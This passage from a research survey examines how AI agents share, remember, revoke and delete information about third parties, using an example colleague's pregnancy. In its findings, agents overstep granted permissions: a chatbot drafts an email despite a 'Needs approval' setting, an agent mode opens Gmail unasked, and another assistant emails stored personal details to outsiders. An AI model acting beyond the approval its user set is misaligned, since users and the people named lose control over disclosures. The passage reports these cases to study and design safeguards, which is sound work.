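- an identifier, the agent giving the authority and the agent receiving it
- the permitted actions, σ
- the purpose of the task, ι
- the policies that apply, π
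- a hash of the previous token, an expiry time and a signature

A trusted service, which is ordinary software and not a language model, signs a new token only if

σᵢ₊₁ ⊆ σᵢ and π₀ ⊆ πᵢ₊₁.

The first condition means that no agent can pass on more authority than it received. The second means that every policy at the start of the chain still applies at the end, and later agents can only add policies.

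Suppose Tom's assistant may read his trip notes, write to the hotel and write to the group. It gives the planning agent a token for the first two actions only. If the planning agent then tries to write to the group, the service blocks the call, so the agent can't share Maya's information there. But the planning agent can still tell the hotel "Maya is pregnant, so no raw fish", because the token permits both reading the notes and writing to the hotel. SentinelAgent also checks the type of output an agent produces, but not the content within a permitted type, so the sentence could pass as a meal request.

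Patil says that the current design "does not model consent" and plans to add a consent scope that would narrow from one token to the next, as authority does. In the example, the scope would specify which medical records a citizen had released and for what purpose. That works well for a citizen who applies for a benefit, because she starts the chain and the records are about her.

Tom's chain starts with him, so a consent scope in its first token would describe what he was willing to share, and every later token would preserve his wishes. Maya's consent needs a separate starting point, such as a signed statement from her or a record of her message that the service can check. Each disclosure would then have to fall within both Tom's authority and Maya's consent. The list of policies might be a good place for her conditions, since the service never lets an agent remove anything from it.

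Patil's tests provide little evidence about this. SentinelAgent stopped all 150 attacks and wrongly blocked none of 366 legitimate requests. But Patil designed both the defence and the benchmark, and built each kind of attack so that at least one of the checks could catch it. None of the ten attack categories concerns consent. The purpose check, which comes closest to Maya's condition about meals, caught only 13% of carefully reworded attacks when used alone.

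Who decides how far the chain may extend also matters. *AgentCap* (2026) lets an administrator set which types of agent may delegate to which, and how many times. But Lee and Lee point out that in most such systems, the agent that holds a token decides how much of the token's authority to pass on. This is convenient because only the planning agent knows how it will divide the work, but it gives the owner of the data no say. Lee and Lee propose letting the owner set an upper limit on re-delegation and the agent choose freely within it.

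Even that limit covers only what a helper can request from the system. Lee and Lee acknowledge that a parent agent can paste anything it holds into its helper's prompt. If the planning agent has read the entry about Maya's pregnancy and mentions the pregnancy in its instructions, the helper receives that information even if the system would not have let it open the entry. Preventing this requires checking the message itself, as Wu and colleagues' gate does.

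## What happens to conditions when information enters an agent's memory?

Tom's planning agent finishes its work when the trip ends, but anything the agents saved about Maya can turn up in a task next year. Memory lets an assistant carry information from one conversation to another, so Tom doesn't have to repeat himself. Some assistants keep the original conversation, but many also have a language model rewrite it as short notes that are easier to search, and those notes can leave out Maya's conditions.

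### How an agent writes a memory

In *AIM*, Johnson, Kumankumah and colleagues (2026) describe the process in a memory service they built at Microsoft. Suppose Tom types, "Maya told me in confidence that she's pregnant, so I can sort out her meals on the trip. What's on the hotel's menu?"

1. A model decides what the message requires: creating, reading, updating or deleting a memory, or none of these. This message requires creating and reading.
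2. The model extracts facts, each as a short text with keywords.
3. It labels each fact private or public.
4. It compares each fact with the existing entries, then adds it, updates an old entry, or does nothing because the memory already contains it.
5. When a later request comes in, the service finds entries with a similar meaning and ranks them by relevance and date.

Other systems leave out the privacy label, and some also summarise entries from time to time. Maya's conditions could disappear like this:

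| Stage | What the memory contains | What has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | "Maya told Tom that she is pregnant." "Tom is arranging meals for the trip." | The confidence, and the link between the pregnancy and the meals |
| Merging with an older entry | "Maya is pregnant and allergic to nuts." | The source, and the difference between what the hotel may and may not know |
| Summary after the trip | "Colleagues: Maya (pregnant, nut allergy), Dan (books restaurants)." | The trip, and with it the expiry |
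| Retrieval a year later | "Maya is pregnant." | Any sign that Tom should have forgotten this |

A careful model might keep more context, but common instructions discourage this. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces several sets of instructions, most adapted from existing memory products. One calls for "atomic" memories, each with one fact and no information about where it came from, and another calls for "the fact itself". Short statements are easier to search, but a model looking for facts about Maya may leave out "in confidence" because it describes a conversation.

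Removing duplicates can also remove conditions. Suppose Priya had let the news slip first, so the memory already contained "Maya is pregnant". When Tom later enters what Maya told him herself, the model could treat it as a duplicate and discard it, along with the conditions she gave him.

### Losing track of who said what

Zhan and colleagues tested how often memory loses the source of a claim. They wrote 350 pairs of conversations that differed only in who made a particular claim. In one pair, the first conversation has the user mention that their home city is Asterhaven. In the second, the same claim appears in a third-party report returned by a tool, and the user never confirms it. The memory should distinguish the two, because only the user's own statement entitles an assistant to change the user's profile.

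They combined seven sets of writing instructions with seven language models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, the model stored at least some of the unconfirmed claims as plain facts. The other combination avoided this only because it stored none of the 350 claims. On average, models dropped 74.0% of the unconfirmed claims, kept 17.8% without the source's limits, and kept 8.2% with them. The models therefore lost the limits on about two-thirds of the claims they kept.

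Zhan and colleagues also compared three instructions directly. The percentages are shares of all unconfirmed claims:

| Instruction | Claims kept | Claims kept without the source's limits |
|---|---|---|
| Keep whatever will be useful later | 25.3% | 21.6% |
| Store the marked passage | 83.5% | 55.8% |
| Store the marked passage, and preserve its speaker, its uncertainty and whether the user endorsed it | 82.5% | 9.9% |

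Asking for the source clearly helps, but about one in eight stored claims still lost their source. The marking also showed the model which passage mattered, which an ordinary assistant would have to work out unaided. More general advice seems to help less. Models given instructions to caveat reported information, adapted from a product called LangMem, still stored 16.0% of the unconfirmed claims as plain facts.

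Keeping a memory's source may have little effect if the source appears only in the memory's text. When agents received memories with no source, they acted about half the time, whether or not the user had authorised the action. Adding the source to the text reduced unauthorised actions only from 50.3% to 40.5%, while a separate label showing what the memory could justify reduced them to 5.8%. In a test of the whole process, from writing the memory to acting on it, labels assigned by a model cut unauthorised actions from 59 in 350 to none, with almost no change in legitimate ones.

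This is good evidence for keeping the source in its own field, as a permission record does. But these labels wouldn't protect Maya, because anything the user types counts as authorised. Tom typed the news about her pregnancy, so it would get the highest label. The permission record needs to show both that Tom told the assistant and that Maya told Tom.

### Secrets that form inside the memory

An assistant can also infer a secret by combining separate notes. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with MemJoin, a benchmark of 288 invented cases. In one case, an early conversation explains that "Wickerway Circuit" is a repayment schedule for people behind on their rent. Other conversations connect the user to that schedule and give a payment date. Later, the user asks for a message to a letting desk about changing the date. The message doesn't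 need to mention the arrears, but the assistant has enough information to disclose them.

Six memory systems supplied notes to the same small model, Qwen3.5-9B, which was told not to volunteer private facts. It revealed the complete secret in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system, compared with 22.9% when it could read every original conversation. A case counted as a disclosure only if the model revealed the complete secret in at least two of three attempts.

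Memory reduced disclosure partly by losing information. But two of the systems, A-Mem and MemGPT, always supplied the service, place and date that made up the secret, and the model still disclosed less than with the full history. To find out why, Yang and colleagues replaced the names and codes that linked the notes, while leaving those three details visible. Disclosure fell from 16.4% to 7.7% with A-Mem and from 15.0% to 1.9% with MemGPT, so disclosure depends on the connections between notes as well as their contents.

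Most of the protections tested had drawbacks. Breaking the connections made answers less helpful, and supplying only one note eliminated the disclosures but reduced the share of tasks completed. A stronger privacy instruction roughly halved disclosure with MemGPT but made no clear difference with A-Mem. A second model that checked each answer before release worked best, but it had been given a description of what the task permitted. Even with no added protection, the assistant completed only about a fifth of the tasks, so the tests provide little evidence of how these measures would affect a more capable one.

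All the secrets in MemJoin belong to the user, but Maya faces the same danger. Tom's assistant might have separate notes that she avoids raw fish, is skipping the wine tasting and has handed over her spring projects. If Tom asks for an email about the team's workload, the assistant could infer from these notes that she is going on maternity leave and say so in the email. Checking GAAP's disclosure log beforehand wouldn't reveal the problem, because none of the notes would have left the system yet.

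### What commercial assistants keep without being asked

Tom may not know that his assistant has saved anything. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (*FORGETMENOT*, 2026) examined the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika in June and July 2026. They created two fictional users, each with about 83 personal details, and mentioned these details during ordinary tasks. They then deleted the chat history, left the assistants' longer-term memory on, and looked for the details in the memory list and in answers to direct questions. On average, the assistants had stored 48.9% of the details without being asked to remember anything.

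In a second version, the user pasted in an email or document containing words such as "remember", then asked the assistant to summarise or rewrite it. Average storage rose to 57.6%. Copilot's share rose from 39.8% to 65.1%, and Claude's from 31.3% to 47.0%. Claude stored none of the identifiers, such as phone numbers and legal names, after the ordinary chats, but half of them after the pasted text.

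Suppose Maya emails Tom, "Please remember that this is just between us", and he pastes her message into his assistant for help with a reply. The word "remember" could prompt the assistant to save her secret, even though she was asking for discretion. Jarin and colleagues didn't test this, because their pasted text contained only the account holder's own details. But the assistants they tested seemed to treat a word inside a document as an instruction from the user, and that mistake doesn't depend on whose details the document contains.

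The memory list is also a poor record of what an assistant has retained. After the ordinary chats, asking about each detail by name revealed about 21 percentage points more of the details than the list did. Gemini and Copilot listed none of the details. So Tom could look through his settings, find no mention of Maya, and wrongly conclude that he had kept his promise.

An assistant can also send stored details to outsiders. Gemini was the only one of the five that sent emails by itself in the tests. When prompts tried to draw out 83 personal details, 59 of them reached an outside recipient at least once, even though none had appeared in the current conversation.

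### When a disclosure comes back

For *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), Taheri, Carrington and colleagues interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States about what they tell AI assistants. Seven welcomed memory because it saved them from explaining their needs again. One blind participant said, "I don't want to keep reminding ChatGPT that I can't see." Taheri and colleagues regard memory as an accessibility feature for people who type slowly or are tired of explaining, so weakening it for everyone would make assistants harder for them to use.

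But assistants also brought up participants' information where it didn't belong. One participant had told an assistant that caregivers prepared things for them in the morning. The assistant then ended every reminder to drink water with advice to have a caregiver loosen the bottle cap, even when no caregiver was there. The same participant kept a separate nutrition persona in another assistant, but that persona's diet advice appeared when they asked where to have dinner with a friend.

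Another participant was doing research for a client when the assistant began attributing the client's information to the participant. It recorded that the participant had worked for organisations they had never worked for. The participant found and corrected the error by regularly asking the assistant what information it had stored, but the client had no chance to do the same. Maya is in the client's position, because she never sees the answers that Tom's assistant gives him.

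Two participants judged the assistant's use of an earlier disclosure by whether it was relevant to the current task. One of them also wanted the assistant to say which remark it was using and why. Eight discussed a button on each message to control whether the assistant remembered it, and four of them didn't want one. One said they couldn't define in advance when a fact would become relevant. Another preferred that the assistant forget information when a project ended, which is close to what Maya asked of Tom.

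### Giving each memory an owner

AIM lets several people and agents share one memory without everyone seeing everything. It checks access before it searches, using this rule:

V(u, m) = (m is public) ∨ (m is private ∧ u owns m)

Here V(u, m) is true if user u may see memory m. If Tom's entry about the pregnancy is private, Dan's requests can't retrieve it, however closely they match it. Only Tom can change or delete it.

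Johnson and colleagues tested AIM on 672 invented interactions among 93 users. GPT-5.4, the best model for privacy labels, assigned 96.0% of them correctly. Any private fact mislabeled as public becomes available to every user. Hints at private facts may be especially easy to mislabel. Models are instructed to treat team events as a sign that information is public, so they could mistake "Maya is skipping the wine tasting" for ordinary event planning.

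AIM was less reliable at maintaining the memory. With its best model for that job, GPT-5.4-mini, it chose exactly the expected operations in 58.8% of interactions. In a review that also counted reasonable alternatives as correct, the figure was 89.5%. Missed updates would matter to Maya if the trip moved and the assistant had to change the expiry date.

The main difficulty for Maya is that the information's owner is the user who entered it, in this case Tom. AIM protects his notes from other users, but this protects Maya only while her interests match his. He can still use the entry for any purpose and keep it forever, and she can't see it.

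### Keeping claims within their source's authority

SAFE-Mem, described by Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Mem*, stores a claim together with what it can be used for. It ranks claims by how strongly they can affect the agent's behaviour:

description < attribute < preference < rule < permission

A description only reports what someone said, while a permission changes what the agent may do. Each claim has a kind, κ, based on its content, and an authority, α, based on where it came from. It can be used only up to the lower of the two:

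λ(c) = min(κ(c), α(c))

Suppose Priya emails Tom, "Maya's pregnant, and you can tell anyone." The second part is worded as a permission, but an email has only the authority of a description, so the assistant can report that Priya wrote it but can't treat it as permission to tell the office. Rewording the email or sending five copies wouldn't raise its authority.

Maya's own email is treated the same way. "Please don't tell our colleagues" is worded as a rule, but it becomes a description because it comes from outside. In SAFE-Mem, authority over Tom's assistant comes only from Tom. He can make Maya's condition binding by asking the assistant to remember and follow it. If he doesn't, her request has no more force than Priya's.

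SAFE-Mem works well for its intended purpose of stopping outsiders from planting false preferences and permissions. On a benchmark of such attacks, it reduced the success rate from 26.7% to 2.6% with GPT-5.6-terra and from 49.8% to 6.2% with GPT-4o-mini. It also included the information users had asked it to remember in its answers more often than an unprotected system did. A stricter defence that withheld everything derived from outside material stopped about as many attacks but returned less than 10% of what users had asked to keep.

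It also records whom a claim's authority covers, so information about one person is less likely to be applied to another. That could have helped the participant whose assistant confused them with a client. But Li and colleagues deliberately keep untrusted claims in memory. Although SAFE-Mem withholds them from requests that need a preference, rule or permission, any user can get them by asking only what someone said. In a shared memory, Dan could ask what Tom had said about Maya and get an answer.

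### Saving only the result

*Purpose IR* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separates what an agent may read to do a task from what it may save afterwards. If a user asks whether they have a meeting reminder, the agent might need to read a message containing a name, a phone number and an address. The user wants only a yes or no, so the agent should save only that answer.

A small language model reads the user's request but not the data, and proposes what the task needs. Ordinary software turns the proposal into a fixed program that specifies which values to look up, how to combine them and which results to save. After the program runs, the software builds a new memory entry from those results alone rather than editing a summary of the original material, so nothing else can remain by accident.

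This gives a guarantee about what the memory can reveal:

If O₁ ≡ₚ O₂, then Facts(O₁) = Facts(O₂).

O₁ and O₂ are two sets of source material, and ≡ₚ means they give the same values for everything program P needs to look up. Facts are what the agent saves. For example, if Tom asks for a list of foods Maya avoids, the saved entry is the same whether his notes attribute the list to pregnancy or to taste. The guarantee covers only what the agent saves and assumes the program correctly represents the request.

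Across 1,200 test cases in three agent frameworks, Purpose IR kept out unauthorised information 99.6% of the time. In 83.3% of cases it both kept that information out and saved what the task needed, compared with 55.8% for a version of FIDES. When the researchers removed the step that builds a new entry, the privacy score fell to 34.9%. In a separate test of 300 more complicated requests, the small model's proposals led to the right program in 194 cases, compared with 288 for a much larger model.

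Purpose IR works with a fixed list of information types, so someone would have to add "foods to avoid" before Tom could use it this way. Chen, Zhao and colleagues' method also takes the purpose from Tom's request, so if he types "save everything Maya told me", it has no condition from Maya to check that request against.

### Whom each remedy protects

AIM protects a user from other users, and SAFE-Mem protects a user from claims that borrow authority. Purpose IR also takes its instructions from the user, but it does the most for the subject, because an assistant can't later reveal a fact it never saved. No test covered Maya's situation, but the three designs imply these results:

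| Event | AIM | SAFE-Mem | Purpose IR, after saving only the food list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan asks a shared memory what Tom said about Maya | Withheld, if the label is private | Released as a report | Only the food list could come out |
| Priya emails that anyone may know | Nothing compares this with Maya's wishes | Stays a report and can't become a permission | Not saved unless Tom's request calls for it |
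| Tom asks about Maya a year later | He gets the pregnancy | He gets the pregnancy | He gets the food list |

None of them makes the assistant forget when the trip ends. Even the food list could reveal Maya's private information if someone read it at the wrong time, so it needs its own recipients and expiry date.

Saving only the result of each task would be a poor default for the blind participant who wants ChatGPT to remember that they can't see. An assistant could instead, by default, keep what users say about their own needs until they change it. For information about other people, it could save only task results, with a permission record attached. It would then have to recognise that "no raw fish for Maya" is about Maya and not Tom, even after the note has been rewritten several times.

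## Can consent be withdrawn after information has spread?

A week before the trip, Maya decides she would rather deal with the hotel herself and tells Tom she no longer wants his assistant to handle either fact about her. By now the assistant has stored Tom's original message, a trip summary and a list of foods she avoids. The hotel knows about her allergy and has the food list.

Her request could mean any of four things:

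| Request | What Tom's assistant has to do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Stop future sharing | Send nothing more about her to anyone | Every stored copy, which Tom's agents can still use |
| Stop using what is held | Keep her information out of all later tasks | The copies themselves |
| Delete the original | Erase Tom's message | The summary, the food list and the hotel's copy |
| Delete everything derived from it | Erase the summary, the food list and their entries in any search index too | The hotel's copy, and whatever people know |

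Deleting Tom's message but continuing to use the summary would do less for Maya than keeping both and using neither. An assistant therefore needs to know whether she wants the information deleted or no longer used. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works and found more research on accumulating and retrieving stored information than on governing it or giving it up.

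### Withdrawing a permission that others depend on

To stop future sharing, a system has to work out which other permissions depended on the one Maya withdrew. Suppose Tom, with Maya's agreement, allowed the hotel to use her allergy information. If she withdraws Tom's permission, the hotel has to stop using the information unless she also gave it on the hotel's own dietary form. Before the withdrawal, a list of current permissions would look the same whether or not she had filled in the form.

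Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *ResidualAuth*, studied pairs of histories like these. They define what a system must remember after a history h as

ρ(h) = {z : hz is valid}.

Here z is any later sequence of grants, withdrawals and uses, and hz is h followed by z. A system can treat two histories as the same only if they allow exactly the same later sequences. Choi and colleagues proved that, with N parties besides the owner, at least 2^(N(N−1)/2) histories can match in who can get permission through whom, yet need different treatment later. For five parties, that is at least 1,024 histories. If nobody can withdraw permission, a list of who has it is enough. Otherwise, the system has to record who granted each permission and what that grant relied on.

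Two language models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, were poor at keeping track of this. They processed a series of events in batches, updating a short set of notes after each batch. They were then told of a withdrawal and had to decide whether an action was still allowed. Using its own notes, Qwen3.6 got both histories right in 57 of 96 pairs, and Gemma 4 did so in 61. With an exact ledger of grants, the counts were 94 and 88. The ledger always fitted within the space allowed for the notes, so lack of room doesn't explain the difference.

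Some sets of notes left out a grant that another permission depended on. In other cases, the notes contained enough information but the model still answered wrongly. Summaries can also make the right answer impossible to find. GPT-5.6 got 30 of 32 pairs right from the full history and none from a short summary, because the two summaries in each pair were identical.

In another test, Qwen proposed eight unauthorised actions in each of two separate runs. In one run, a program checked each action against the ledger and blocked all eight. In the other, there was no check and all eight went ahead. These tests concern permission for actions such as exporting data, not personal facts. Still, they suggest that Tom's assistant should keep Maya's grants in a ledger outside the model and have ordinary software check it before every message.

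### Marking a record as withdrawn

Many memory systems keep a fact after a newer one replaces it, but mark the old one as invalid. This practice, called soft revocation, preserves a history for audits. It could also satisfy a request to stop using information, as long as searches exclude facts marked invalid.

In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested this with five memory systems: Graphiti, Zep, mem0, langmem and cognee. They gave each system an old company policy and its replacement. In one scenario, the old policy let agents send personal information to outside vendors and the new one forbade it. An agent then searched the memory to answer an ordinary question and chose between a safe action and an unsafe one. They ran nine scenarios with nine models, with ten trials of each combination.

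Shen and colleagues conclude that no system enforces revocation by default, but their results are more mixed. When they wrote the policies directly into memory, langmem and cognee deleted the old policy, and mem0 withheld it by default. When the change arrived as ordinary text, as Maya's would, those three systems recorded no revocation in any of the nine scenarios. Graphiti recorded it in four and Zep in six. But Graphiti still returned the old policy when it was marked as revoked, and Zep didn't show the mark to the application.

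To measure the effect on agents, Shen and colleagues used Graphiti and a version of mem0 set to return expired records. Both returned the old policy every time and ranked it above the new one. Agents took the unsafe action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials, and in 94.4% of those about sending personal information to vendors. Telling the agents to disregard superseded facts reduced the overall rate only to 37.2%, because the models weren't shown which fact was superseded. Filtering out the marked records reduced it to zero.

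They then built a guard that checks every search result before the agent sees it. The guard withholds records marked as revoked, then withholds the older of any two records that conflict. If it can't tell which is older, it keeps both and reports the conflict. An earlier version guessed which was older from the order of the search results. On one system, it withheld the current policy and raised the rate of unsafe actions from zero to 100%.

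The final guard worked as well as the simple filter when there were marks to read. When the change arrived as ordinary text, the guard eliminated unsafe actions with mem0 but only reduced them from 364 to 315 of 810 trials with Zep. With cognee, unsafe actions rose slightly, from 44 to 53, because the guard also withheld some current facts.

This guard looks for facts that are out of date, which wouldn't help Maya. She is still pregnant after she withdraws her permission, so no newer record contradicts "Maya is pregnant". The system has to mark the permission as withdrawn and check for that mark whenever a search finds the fact.

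*RAMPART* (2026) describes a way to enforce the result of that check by removing an item from the prompt before the model's next call, instead of relying on the model to follow an instruction to ignore it. In a test that removed a tool's description, the model then neither called the tool nor mentioned its name. The same method could keep "Maya is pregnant" out of the prompt, but the trip summary could still reveal her pregnancy.

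### What survives deletion

Deleting the original often leaves the information available elsewhere. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) gives examples from three commercial assistants. After a user asked ChatGPT to forget a fact, it used that fact in its next answer. Copilot removed a fact from its saved memories but mentioned it again because it was still in the chat history. Gemini let the user delete individual messages, but its earlier replies still revealed their contents.

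In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) measured how much an agent can reveal after a deletion. They gave agents invented secrets, had software copy the stored records into a summary, and deleted the record containing the secret. In two groups of 200 cases, one direct question to Qwen2.5-7B recovered the secret 68% and 64% of the time. Agents that had never received the secret did not reveal it in any case. The recovery rates are unsurprising because the summary repeated the records word for word.

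In a second test, Saleh and colleagues stored the three parts of a secret code separately, along with the rule for joining them, so that the complete code appeared nowhere. Three small models still reconstructed it in 62% to 99% of cases. When one part was missing, no model recovered the whole code, but they usually revealed the remaining parts. A deletion can therefore fail even if a search for the secret finds nothing.

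The audit can also give a false pass. In one version of the test, the scoring program expected answers in a different format from the one the models had been told to use. It recorded no recoveries of the secret for two models, although about three-quarters of their replies contained it.

Saleh and colleagues also tested a filter that prevents a deleted secret from being stored again. When the system deletes a secret, it saves a coded fingerprint of it and compares new entries with that fingerprint. Maya would need something similar, because if the assistant erased everything about her, including her withdrawal, an email from Priya the next day could put the pregnancy back into memory with no conditions attached. But the filter catches only exact matches, so a reworded entry such as "Maya's expecting" would get through. The assistant probably has to keep a protected record that Maya has withdrawn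 permission for information about her health, even after it deletes the information.

### Following the derivations

To delete everything derived from Tom's message, a system needs to know which memories came from it. Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, records which earlier messages were in the prompt each time the model writes a new one. If m is the message to delete, the full set to remove is

Dep(m) = {m} ∪ Dep(m′) for every m′ written with m in its prompt.

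The set includes the replies written with m in the prompt, the replies written with those replies in the prompt, and so on. If Tom's message was in the prompt for the trip summary, and the summary was in the prompt for a later note, all three are deleted. DeLLM keeps the set smaller by giving the model only the five most relevant earlier messages at a time.

Ohrimenko tested it with 100 invented people, asking about a fact before and after deleting it. Accuracy on the deleted facts fell from 100% to 2.5%, while accuracy on the other facts stayed at or near 100%. An ordinary assistant that was only asked to forget still answered 96% to 98.5% of the questions correctly. In a test with longer facts, one model's accuracy on the facts it was asked to forget rose from 89% to 95% after the request, possibly because the request repeated them.

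Searching for similar text and deleting the matches worked less well than DeLLM. A search broad enough to match DeLLM's deletion rate removed so much unrelated material that accuracy on the other facts fell to about 26%. But a record of which text was derived from which can't connect two messages that a person wrote independently. If Tom separately types "no wine for Maya", deleting his first message won't remove the second. Ohrimenko leaves agents and tools to future work.

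In *MemShift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deleted records from the simulated emails, calendars and notes of invented people, then asked existing memory systems about the facts those records had supplied. A-Mem, mem0 and MemOS still answered 55% to 67% of the questions, while LightRAG, HippoRAG 2 and Cognee answered about 10%.

They also tested what happens when consent is withdrawn. After an agent lost permission to use some of a person's records, it still answered 94.8% of the questions it should have refused if its memory didn't track what each item was derived from. When the memory recorded what the model had read as it wrote each item, the agent answered 63.0% of those questions, but also refused 36.0% of the questions it should have answered. Blocking by this record caught the wrong items because a model's answer doesn't always depend on what the model read. These figures come from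 only five simulated people, and the 36.0% is especially uncertain, with a 95% interval from zero to 79%.

A system that stored no derived memories worked much better. It searched the original records for each question, leaving out the forbidden ones, and answered only 3.2% of the questions it should have refused. But in ordinary use it was about 26 percentage points less accurate than the researchers' best memory, which had the advantage of exact rules for calculating most answers.

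### Making derived memories unreadable

Even a complete list of derived memories may not be enough to erase the information, because deleted text can survive in backups and unused parts of a database. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, found that the delete function in one version of mem0 copied the old text into a history table. Their own system, LinEra, encrypts every memory and makes the key of each derived memory depend on the keys of the items it came from.

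Suppose the assistant wrote its trip summary from Tom's message about Maya and Ravi's message about his budget. The keys would be

k_Tom = F(S, t_Tom)

k_Ravi = F(S, t_Ravi)

k_summary = HKDF(k_Tom ‖ k_Ravi ‖ F(S, t_summary)).

Each t is a random tag for one item, S is the system's secret, and F calculates a key from the two. HKDF is a standard function that turns its inputs into a new key, and ‖ joins those inputs together. To make Tom's message unreadable, the system "punctures" S, replacing it with a version that can calculate F for every tag except t_Tom. Nobody can then recalculate k_Tom, or k_summary, which depends on it, so the summary and anything derived from it become unreadable too. So do encrypted copies in old backups, and the system doesn't have to find them.

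The guarantee depends on listing the right parents. LinEra's strict rule counts everything in the prompt when the model wrote the memory. A looser rule counts only the three most similar items. Ameur and colleagues compared these rules by planting secrets, such as door codes, in long conversations and having a model write memories from them. They then deleted the secrets and gave an attacker every file and the system's current keys. The table shows how many secrets the attacker recovered, counting those where only the topic leaked:

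| Method | Small model, 35 secrets | Larger model, 71 secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 35 | 70 |
| A separate key for each item | 22 | 67 |
| Linked keys, three most similar parents | 3 | 13 |
| Linked keys, everything in the prompt | 0 | 0 |

Separate keys protect the deleted message but not the copies the model made of it. The larger model copied 60 of the 71 secrets word for word into other memories, so a more capable model made the problem worse.

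The strict rule also destroys memories that have nothing to do with the secret. Forgetting a random 1% of the messages erased 74.8% of the small model's derived memories and 73.0% of the larger model's. If a memory draws on f original messages and the user forgets a share p of all messages, its chance of surviving is about

(1 − p)^f.

At p = 0.01, a memory based on 4 messages has a 96% chance of surviving, but one based on 100 has a 37% chance. The models in the main tests wrote memories from whole conversations plus earlier summaries, so many memories depended on more than 100 messages. When the models wrote from four messages at a time, forgetting 1% of messages erased only about 4% of memories. With the small model, these shorter notes also led to better answers.

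A system can also rewrite lost memories from the messages that remain. With the larger model, a score for answer quality fell from 27.8 to 13.8 after the system forgot 1% of messages, then rose to 27.9 after it rewrote the lost memories.

Rewriting would matter if Maya withdrew consent only for her pregnancy to be shared and still wanted Tom to arrange her meals. Tom typed her pregnancy and her nut allergy in one message, so forgetting that message would also erase the allergy, and the kitchen might never learn about it. The assistant would first need to save the allergy as a separate entry, using a prompt that leaves out the pregnancy.

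Ameur and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't remove the same information from another source or recover copies that left the system before the request. If Priya had also told Tom about the pregnancy, her message would have to be deleted separately. The hotel's copy of the allergy information isn't encrypted with any key that Tom's assistant controls.

### Copies outside the system

*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that when a user withdraws consent partway through a task, other agents may carry on as if it still applied, and recipients may already have stored the data. A trust authority that releases keys to approved recipients could refuse the hotel a new key, but it couldn't take back what the hotel had already decrypted. Tom's assistant can only notify the hotel, rely on any promise the hotel made, and ask for evidence that it has complied.

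Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people have their data erased in several situations, including when they withdraw the consent that justified its use and no other legal ground remains. Exceptions apply, such as for records an organisation must keep by law. If an organisation has made the data public, it must also take reasonable steps to tell others who are processing it that the person wants links and copies removed.

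Article 19 requires an organisation that erases data to tell everyone to whom it disclosed that data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If the person the data is about asks who those recipients are, the organisation must tell her. If Tom's employer is the organisation responsible, it would have to notify the hotel. The hotel would then have to decide whether it had its own grounds for keeping its record of the allergy, such as Maya's dietary form. If it erased the record because of her request, it would have to notify its caterer.

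Notices can reach everyone who has the information only if each holder knows whom they gave it to. A disclosure log like GAAP's would give Tom's employer a list of recipients, but it wouldn't show whom the hotel had told. A careless notice could also spread the information further. "Please delete the fact that Maya is pregnant" would reveal the pregnancy to a hotel that had received only a food list. A safer notice would identify the original message by a reference number and go only to those who received the item.

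The hotel's agent could reply that it has run its delete command. *AfterDeleteBench* would give Tom good reason to ask whether the command also deleted summaries and backups.

### After someone has acted on the information

Withdrawing consent can still stop some actions that haven't happened yet. Choi and colleagues give the example of an agent that schedules a data export before its manager loses permission. The export should go ahead only if the permissions that remain when it is due to run allow it. Similarly, Tom's assistant should check Maya's permission just before it sends an email to the hotel, even if it already checked when it wrote the email.

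Completed actions are harder to reverse. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* describes an agent that gives a user's address to one restaurant, fails to get a table, and moves on to another. The first restaurant still has the address. Similarly, the hotel can cancel a special food order for Maya, but the chef will still know why it was placed. Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier use unlawful, so the hotel did nothing wrong by acting on the allergy while it had permission.

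Undoing a decision can also reveal the reason for it. Suppose Tom's assistant chose a museum over the thermal baths because Maya is pregnant. If it switches the group back to the baths on the day she withdraws her consent, her colleagues may wonder what changed. She may prefer to keep the museum visit and have the assistant stop using her pregnancy in later decisions.

If a colleague has already learned that Maya is pregnant, nobody can make the colleague forget it. Tom can tell Maya who knows and ask the colleague not to repeat it. Maya can then decide whether to announce the pregnancy before someone else does.

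## Who can consent for people who are not using the agent?

Maya could withdraw her permission only because she had learned that Tom's assistant held her information. Many people in her position never find out. When an assistant asks its user before sending a message, the person the message is about doesn't see the question. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, uses the term "invisible processing" when people don't know that an organisation is handling their information. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of a January 2026 report on agents, warns that this can stop people from exercising their rights. It adds that a personal assistant may need information about the people its user deals with.

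Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026, looking only at permissions that users can set. Most of the proposals protect the user from an agent that makes mistakes or follows planted instructions, and only one considers a malicious user. These protections don't help Maya if Tom clicks "approve".

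The commercial agents didn't always give users much control either. Claude's chatbot offered "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked" for each permission. With "Needs approval" selected, it still created an email draft without asking, and said afterwards that it had inferred permission from the prompt. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action covered by a permission, with no way to agree in advance, but its agent mode opened Gmail in a remote browser without asking. Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, had no setting to revoke a session's access to a folder. The companies may have changed these products since. Even a reliable "Needs approval" setting would ask only Tom, not the other people whose information is involved.

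### Five ways to settle the question

The most obvious remedy is to ask Maya. She knows how it could hurt her if the news got out, and she can correct a permission record that misstates her conditions. But she may not answer before the hotel's deadline, and asking can itself disclose information. If Priya was the source, the question would give her away. Someone else could also see "May I tell the hotel you're pregnant?" on Maya's phone.

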